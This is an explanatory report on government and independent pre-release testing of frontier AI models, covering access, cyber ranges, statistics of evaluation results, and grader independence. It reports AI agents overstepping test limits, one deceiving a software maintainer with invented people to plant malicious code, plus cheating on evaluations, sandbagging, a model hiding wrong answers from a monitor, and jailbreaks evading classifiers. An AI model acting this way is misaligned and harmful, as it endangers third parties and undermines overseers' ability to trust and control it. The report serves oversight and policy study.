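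A tester who has studied several companies' models may unintentionally pass one company's trade secrets to another. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions. In a government, a clean team would presumably need to be separate from the officials who buy AI services, because those officials could use a company's secrets in negotiations.

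Governments also have secrets to protect, including their test questions. The company may be able to see these if the model stays on its own servers, where the weights are safer. Moving the model to a classified government network protects the questions better, but the company then has to trust officials with the weights, its most valuable property. Secure enclaves, sealed-off parts of a computer that protect both sides' data, might eventually solve this. Charnock and colleagues think enclaves still need to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale.

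The developer may also have to restrict its own staff's access to the model. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the government's review, and Nolan took this to mean the company's employees. If she is right, the rule would partly close the gap in oversight of internal use, at least during the review. It would also slow down companies that use their best models to write code, which would give them a reason to offer officials less time. Engineers would presumably still need access to fix any problems the testers found, but the reports don't specify any exceptions.

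### Models that acted on real systems during tests

After models attacked real systems during cyber tests in summer 2026, developers and testers had to consider how to contain a model, as well as how to protect it from people with passwords and nondisclosure agreements.

The incidents had different causes. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face got around restrictions on internet access while running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In Meta's case, the testing company, Irregular, made a mistake. Irregular told reporters that the Meta model had not escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and that Anthropic had disclosed the same type of mistake a week earlier. UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access so the models could download tools.

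AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the fullest account by a government tester. The institute set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. The models took 19 unauthorised actions, in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate incidents.

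In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute had not been monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

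AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own test. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. The testers also gave the agents no instruction against deceiving people or misusing the internet, because they thought models trained to behave well would not need one. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not be certain whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

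### What testers changed afterwards

UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is tightening network controls on its cyber tests. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block an action, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR.

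OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident while it isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. It also began encrypting Astra's checkpoints, monitoring all internal use where the model could operate tools, and requiring alignment tests before staff could use the model. These measures address internal use directly, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model passes the tests.

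Both organisations also built safer versions of the tests. OpenAI added a tempting but off-limits target to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack this target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. UK AISI tested Astra on difficult hacking challenges with a fake internet, in which other AI models simulated every website and response. Astra broke the rules in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, for instance by attacking simulated software projects, and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

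The outside test therefore found a problem that OpenAI's own test had missed, which is a good argument for giving testers access. But a fake internet is less realistic. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. When OpenAI published the results, the institute was still investigating how much this affected the model's behaviour.

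Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment. The company then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

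Neither side has publicly given a reason for the decision. The July incident is one possible explanation. Another is American pressure to keep the strongest models in the US, since only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. But that wouldn't fully explain the decision, because UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 while that model was under similar restrictions.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Judging by the published terms, he is right, because Anthropic's memorandum with the British government does not promise access to any model.

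## How are dangerous capabilities measured, and how far can a result be trusted?

Testers have to turn a worry, such as criminals using a model to break into companies, into something they can measure. Success in a well-run test is good evidence that the model has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have made too few attempts or given the model poor tools, or the model may have held back. Neither result settles whether the model is safe to release.

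### From a harm to a score

Testers usually choose a harm and then look for tasks that stand in for it. In UK AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, the harm was an attacker taking over a company's network without human help.

The simplest hacking tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

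Each puzzle tests only one skill, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do every step may still fail to complete the whole attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, also criticizes the puzzles for being unrealistic and rarely including the monitoring that defenders do. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers, services and vulnerabilities. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

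Testers then decide what tools the model gets and how long it can work. A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to software, often called a scaffold, that runs its commands and returns the results. They usually measure the limit on its work in tokens, and AISI allowed up to 100 million for each attempt.

The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers run it repeatedly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 never finished, so counting only completed attempts would not have distinguished it from a model that failed at the start.

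Scoring is easy when a computer can check whether the model has taken over a machine. Scoring a written answer about virology is harder because an expert or another AI model has to mark it. Models that mark answers also make mistakes, and AISI has published a statistical method for estimating how reliable they are.

The last step is to infer a level of risk. AISI was careful in interpreting Mythos Preview's three successes. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. It would not say whether the model could beat good defences, because the range had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

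The British and American institutes used simpler tasks when they first tested models together, in late 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release, for abilities in biology, hacking and software development. In the American team's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

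### A network with no planted way in

AISI reported that by May 2026 a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

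AISI needed a harder range, so it spent five months on one called Zero Energy, working with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research systems each have a separate forest in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and administrators have to use a dedicated workstation. Earlier ranges had a weak path built in for the model to find, but Zero Energy does not.

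The model starts at a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no network account. It has to recover the scrambled password, or hash, of the main administrator in the research section. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agents received only this objective.

The table shows the successful runs on all three ranges.

| Model | Range | Successful runs |
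|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Cooling Tower | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
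| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and that model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

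The models also used methods that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be at a real company with good security:

- **Safeguards.** AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off.
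- **Defenders.** The range had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for an attack or responding to one.
- **Windows security.** AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, protects login secrets such as password hashes, which may matter in a test whose goal was a password hash.
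- **Updates.** The computers had only the security updates available before September 2026.
- **The starting point.** A mistake in setting up the router let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network. They could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards.

The router mistake weakens the result the most, because AISI wanted to test an attack from outside and the mistake let the models start partway in. They still had to get from there to the administrator's hash, and nobody had made that part easy, so the test remains strong evidence about it. Real companies also misconfigure routers, but AISI would have to repair the range and rerun the test to learn whether the models can get through the outer layer.

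Other differences from real life made the attack harder. The simulated company had no staff to trick and none of the old, forgotten machines found on most networks. AISI also thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results.

### How much does a model help a person?

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. In biology that is often the main question, because someone who wants to make a virus still has to do the laboratory work. Even a high score on thousands of virology questions doesn't show that a beginner using the model would succeed at that work.

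The most direct way to measure dangerous capabilities is a randomised trial. The research organisation Active Site ran one between June and August 2025 and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. The control group could use only the internet, while the other group could also use AI models. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

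In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group. That is about four people against five, too small a difference to draw a conclusion from. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 could therefore have done anything from reducing a novice's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

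The trial took a whole summer, and its results came out about half a year later. Government testers who get a week with an unreleased model can't run a trial like this, so they have to use faster substitutes, such as questions and written plans, and assume that the results carry over to laboratory work. By December 2026 the models in the trial were also far behind the frontier, so its findings don't set an upper limit on how much current models can help a novice.

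### What can a run of failures prove?

A model that fails a hacking task 10 times out of 10 may still be able to do it, because its true success rate could be as high as about 26%.

If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all 10 with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This is about 5% at *p* = 0.26 and smaller at any higher *p*, so after 10 straight failures testers can rule out success rates above 26% with 95% confidence. They can't rule out a rate of 15%, at which 10 straight failures would happen about one time in five.

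More runs lower the bound, but slowly: it is still about 6% after 50 failures. For larger numbers, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 failures. If each run on a range like Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and take more than six months one after another. Testers could run many copies at once, but they might have only a week and a small team to check what happened.

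A success rate of a few percent can be enough for a criminal. If an attack worked 5% of the time and each attempt cost $168, the attacker would need 20 attempts on average, at a total cost of about $3,400. A testing team that made 10 attempts would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes.

The same arithmetic applies to good results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which puts its true success rate above about 78% at 95% confidence. Mythos Preview first succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A later checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10, but the difference could be luck. The later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never done, and that makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimates,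 even without a new release.

One remedy is to do more runs where the estimate is uncertain. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that does this and stops testing where the estimate is already precise. If a model has succeeded on one task 20 times in a row, another run would be more informative on a task with mixed results.

But the calculation accounts only for chance and assumes that the runs share no fault. If the scaffold cuts off every long command, 50 failures can all have that same cause. The errors described next also affect every run, so more runs would not correct them.

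### Weak elicitation and small budgets

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a public set of cyber ranges and tools for running them, illustrates how much elicitation can matter. The best of six systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 working through the company's coding tool, Codex, solved 16.1% of the tasks that involved breaking into web applications and 31.7% of those that involved going further into a network. When the researchers gave it more concrete hints, the figures rose to 33.0% and 46.3%.

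The higher figures partly reflect the hints the model received, so the lower figures are a better guide to what it does alone. But a skilled attacker can also give hints, and the higher figures better indicate what the model might do with that help.

Results also depend on how many tokens a model can use during the test. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its first two ranges. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power the models used while working, and the researchers saw no plateau. If a model completed four more steps when its budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, it would complete roughly another four when the budget rose to 100 million. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore understate what the model can do.

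AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, also concluded that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. Small budgets can also distort estimates of progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI based that estimate on a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many, and even its fastest run used about 22 million, judging by the cost. With a limit of 2.5 million, AISI would presumably have recorded 12 failures.

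Testers can respond by raising the budget until the score stops improving. If it keeps improving, they can publish the curve of score against budget, so that readers can see what an attacker with a larger budget might achieve. They can also give several people time to improve the scaffold and instructions on practice tasks, then score the model on different tasks, since the team could otherwise tune its tools to the answers. AISI has published a protocol for such experiments. Permission to fine-tune the model also helps.

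### Answers from training, and cheating

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, while test answers in its training data make it look more capable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. The hacking challenges that the American institute gave o1 in 2024 were also public, so testers would have good reason to distrust a high score on them today.

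The usual remedy is to write new tasks and keep them private. Zero Energy was new when the Astra models attacked it, and nobody had planted a solution where they could read it, so they are unlikely to have succeeded from memory. The Last Ones is a weaker test than it was, because AISI had published a detailed description of it by April 2026 and later models may have been trained on that description. AISI has now published a technical report on Zero Energy as well. Outsiders need such reports to judge how good a test is, but the details in them make the test less useful for later models.

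A model can also score points without doing the task. A hacking agent, for example, might find the flag in a file that a tester left behind, without breaking into anything. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automatic score is therefore less convincing by itself, and someone has to check how the model got the answer, which is slow when a run lasts 15 hours. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely.

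Most testers would count an unplanned route around the problem as cheating, but finding unplanned routes was the whole purpose of the Zero Energy range. When the models exploited the router mistake, they did what a good hacker does, although it spoiled part of the measurement.

### Models that recognise a test

In April 2026 AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

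An agent that can do this can probably also tell when it is being tested. It might then underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6 Astra has hidden deliberate wrong answers from a monitor when OpenAI instructed it to. Testers therefore might not notice if a model chose to sandbag, though following an instruction to do so is different from choosing to.

Sandbagging can't explain a success, so this objection doesn't apply to the Zero Energy results. It applies to failures and to tests of how a model tends to behave. Recognizing a test could even raise a model's hacking score. A model that would hesitate to attack a real company may attack a simulated one without reservation, because it has correctly worked out that nobody will be hurt. The score would then fairly measure the model's ability, but it would be a poor guide to how the model would behave toward a real company.

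Testers can remove names and other clues from the sandbox and make the simulated world more convincing. They can also look for hidden ability directly. In late 2025 AISI published the results of a game in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them, using ten methods. The second team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Training a suspect model on even a single correct answer brought out its full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This hardly matters in a capability evaluation, because testers want the higher score. However, they need permission to fine-tune the model to use this method.

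### Why a capability result doesn't show that a release is safe

A success on Zero Energy shows that a particular version of a model, with a particular scaffold and budget, could carry out a difficult attack in the conditions of the range. AISI switched off the safeguards that customers face, so the result is not evidence that customers will be able to do the same. It also does not show that the attack would work against a company whose security staff notice an intruder within the 15 hours that a median run took.

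It is harder to conclude from a model's failures that it lacks a dangerous capability. If both Astra models had failed every run, OpenAI could still have improved the finished product after AISI's tests, as the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview shows can happen. Users could have built a better scaffold within a month. With many thousands of people trying, someone would probably have found an approach that a small team missed in four days.

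Different tests of the same model can also point in different directions. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". Someone who had read only the last figure might have expected it to struggle against a hardened network. In AISI's range it won every completed run. The two results don't contradict each other, because attacking a whole network offers more ways to succeed than finding a new flaw in one well-made product. (The model also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so what people find difficult is evidently not a perfect guide to what a model will.)

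Two models with similar scores can also pose different risks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models similarly capable of cyber attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics using such comparisons to argue for less alarm about Mythos. The scores support the sceptics on capability, but the danger of a release also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards hold and how quickly defenders repair their systems. A capability evaluation with the safeguards off measures none of these.

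## Who grades the results, and who decides what follows?

Under all the testing agreements and Executive Order 14409, the developer decides whether to release its model, whatever the testers find. The order lets one official, the NSA director, set the secret threshold and apparently decide which models cross it.

### Five jobs

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks. Somebody wrote the tasks, somebody gave them to the model, and somebody counted the successes. Somebody then has to interpret that score, perhaps as a sign that the model could break into a small company but not a bank, and somebody has to decide whether to release the model, delay it or offer it only to chosen customers.

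A company that does all five jobs itself could pick tasks its model is bad at, stop testing after a few attempts, or call a worrying score manageable, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The table shows who does each job under four systems.

| Job | Developer self-testing | CAISI's agreements | UK AISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | Developer | CAISI | UK AISI, sometimes with private security firms | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director sets the threshold |
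| Running it | Developer or a firm it hires | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | UK AISI | The order names nobody |
| Scoring it | Developer or a firm it hires | CAISI | UK AISI | The order names nobody |
| Interpreting the score | Developer | CAISI, which advises the developer | UK AISI, often in a public report | Apparently the NSA director |
| Deciding what happens | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, though officials help choose early users |

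Developers don't always grade themselves leniently, as OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for its two Astra models shows.

Government testers don't always write their own tests. UK AISI has 95 capture-the-flag tasks, and it built the advanced ones with two private firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder. Irregular also tests models for developers, including the Meta model that broke into another firm's systems. Irregular's help saves the institute work, but the institute must make sure the tasks don't reach the developers.

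It is less clear who would run the tests under the American order. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, CAISI may still run many of the tests.

### The NSA director's two roles

Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticised the order in an October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. She objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

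The Federal Register text makes the director responsible for the threshold, but says only that developers can ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. Liu's reading is still probably right, since the order names nobody else to make that decision.

The NSA's test could overstate a model's abilities, and the developer may then lose weeks to a pointless review. It could also miss a dangerous ability, and the model would then be released without a review. In both cases, the office that made the error would also have to notice it. Liu adds that companies have less reason to volunteer when they can't see the test or check that officials apply it equally to their competitors.

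She proposes giving the technical work to federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit or university-run laboratories that do research for the government. Her candidates are parts of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, all of which already do classified work. The full memo, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), sets out five steps:

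1. The officials named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to a laboratory.
3. The laboratory tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. It reports that the model "exceeds threshold" or "does not exceed threshold", or that the result is "undetermined", and explains its methods and their limits.
5. The NSA director makes the final decision.

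Liu estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for an initial 15 to 30 evaluations annually. Her precedent is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors write a security report and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. (Cloud companies usually hire and pay those assessors, so FedRAMP is better evidence that the two jobs can be separated than that the assessors are impartial.)

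One objection is that the process would leave less time for testing. If the Pentagon took four days to assign a model, the laboratory five to write its report and the NSA three to decide, only 18 of the 30 days would remain. Losing 12 days would matter, although government testers have often had only about a week.

Security is also a concern, because every extra organisation that handles an unreleased model or a classified test is another target for spies. Liu replies that the laboratories already have secure facilities and must disclose their activities to the agencies that sponsor them.

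Involving three organisations could also make responsibility less clear. If the NSA misjudges a model today, Congress knows whom to question, but three organisations could blame one another. Liu's plan mostly avoids this by leaving the final decision with the director, who would have to document it. If the director overruled the laboratory, the disagreement would at least be on record.

The plan's main weakness is that the laboratories would be independent of developers but not of the Pentagon, which sponsors them and includes the NSA. A laboratory that wants more Pentagon work may hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is flawed. Liu concedes that the laboratories are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement. That seems right, because even a deferential laboratory would notice some errors.

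Liu rejects CAISI as the assessor because it has too little money and isn't a national security agency. But her plan would cost two to five times CAISI's annual budget every year, and CAISI could hire many more testers with that money. CAISI's agreements also already allow classified testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* separately proposes a federally funded laboratory under the Commerce Department. That laboratory would be further from the NSA than any of Liu's candidates.

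### Testers who work for politicians

On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The account is consistent with the earlier Reuters story about moving three CAISSI officials under Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross.

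Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on matters such as bioweapons, or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on risks from his science advisory council, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

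That reply neither confirms nor denies the new reporting line, but two separate news reports make it fairly credible. Neither report contains evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The president could already influence CAISI, since it belongs to a department whose secretary he can dismiss.

The change gives Kratsios and Cairncross several roles. Under the order, the NSA director consults both of them about the threshold. CAISSI is the government's main alternative source of technical advice, and if they also supervise it, it is no longer separate from the people making the decision.

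UK AISI is formally in a similar position, because its parent department also negotiates with AI companies over investment and public services. A press release accompanying the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AI as central to "national renewal". Ministers who say that have some reason to dislike bad news about a company they hope to make a deal with.

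The institute has been more open than its position would suggest. In September 2026 AISI published a post headlined "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", although the British government has a partnership with OpenAI. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.) It also disclosed that it had failed to contain the agents it was testing that July. But this openness depends on the current ministers and managers, and the published agreements would not stop their successors from ending it.

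### Graders paid by those they grade

Developers also use private testers. Testers paid by the developer have a conflict of interest, because those who report bad results may not get the next contract. The external auditors promised in the September accord could face the same problem.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories had to submit a yearly pollution audit, but they chose and paid the auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

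The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- **Rechecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
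- **Accuracy bonus.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so their honesty depended largely on who hired, paid and checked them.

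Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

The lesson about incentives applies to AI better than the numbers do. Someone rechecking a factory's wastewater takes the same measurement at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks. A useful recheck of an AI model would need the same model version, scaffold and token budget, because otherwise two honest teams could get very different scores.

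Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. Random assignment achieves little if only two firms are qualified. The direction of the bias is also harder to predict with AI, because a factory always wants a low pollution reading, while an AI company may welcome a high hacking score as proof that its model is the best but want a low score for misbehaviour.

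The most important difference is that Gujarat's plants couldn't dismiss an assigned auditor and the regulator could shut them down, whereas an AI developer can decline a government test. UK AISI relies on Anthropic for access to its models, though not for money, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting it test the model first. If a tester fears losing access, it has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who fears losing a fee.

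Rechecks look like the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A government could have a second team repeat one evaluation in five, chosen at random after the first team had finished. This would cost far less than repeating every test and would give the first team a reason to be careful.

### Who may publish?

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the executive order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Five months later, the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing.

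Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within weeks. In a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer repairs them. But that is no reason for CAISI to stop publishing overall scores or general conclusions, which UK AISI continues to release. The pause evidently had exceptions, since CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 that July.

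When a government tester says nothing publicly, the company it tested can describe the results. After the dispute over Fable 5, the public had only two accounts of what CAISI thought of the safeguards, one from Anthropic and a less flattering one from an unnamed official. A short public statement from CAISI could have settled which account was fairer.

Some of UK AISI's reports name the model tested. One covers GPT-5.5's hacking ability and safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Other findings are more general. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. It also says that, of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. Figures like these show whether the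 industry is improving, but a customer can't use them to choose a product unless the institute names the models.

The British memoranda don't give developers the right to edit or veto a report, or the institute the right to publish one. Outsiders can't tell whether unpublished agreements, including CAISI's, grant either right.

A developer has good reasons to ask for a draft of the testers' report, because it can correct mistakes about how its model works and point out details that would expose a trade secret or an unrepaired flaw. But a developer that can delay the report indefinitely can also suppress it. A sensible agreement would give the developer a short fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to comment on accuracy and security. The testers would have the final say on their conclusions and state in the report if they had removed anything.

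Publishing separate results is especially useful when a developer and a government reach different conclusions, as they did with the June jailbreak. GPT-6 Astra is a clearer example. OpenAI's own test suggested the model behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI found that it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

Both results could be right, because AISI's simulated internet gave the model far more to misuse than OpenAI's test did. But someone who saw only one would get a misleading picture. To its credit, OpenAI included AISI's findings in its account of the model.

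### What a bad result can lead to

Some government tests have led to fixes. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI both described such work with CAISI and UK AISI in autumn 2025.

OpenAI reported that in July 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. The flaws looked harmless by themselves, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

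Anthropic reported a slower and more extensive repair. Government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so the company's classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic said it redesigned part of its safeguards to deal with that whole type of attack, not just the one example. In the Fable 5 case, too, the company made further changes after CAISI and the NSA tested its first attempt, according to the official who spoke to Axios.

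These cases show that government testers can find problems a developer's own staff missed, but not how often they do, because the companies chose which cases to disclose.

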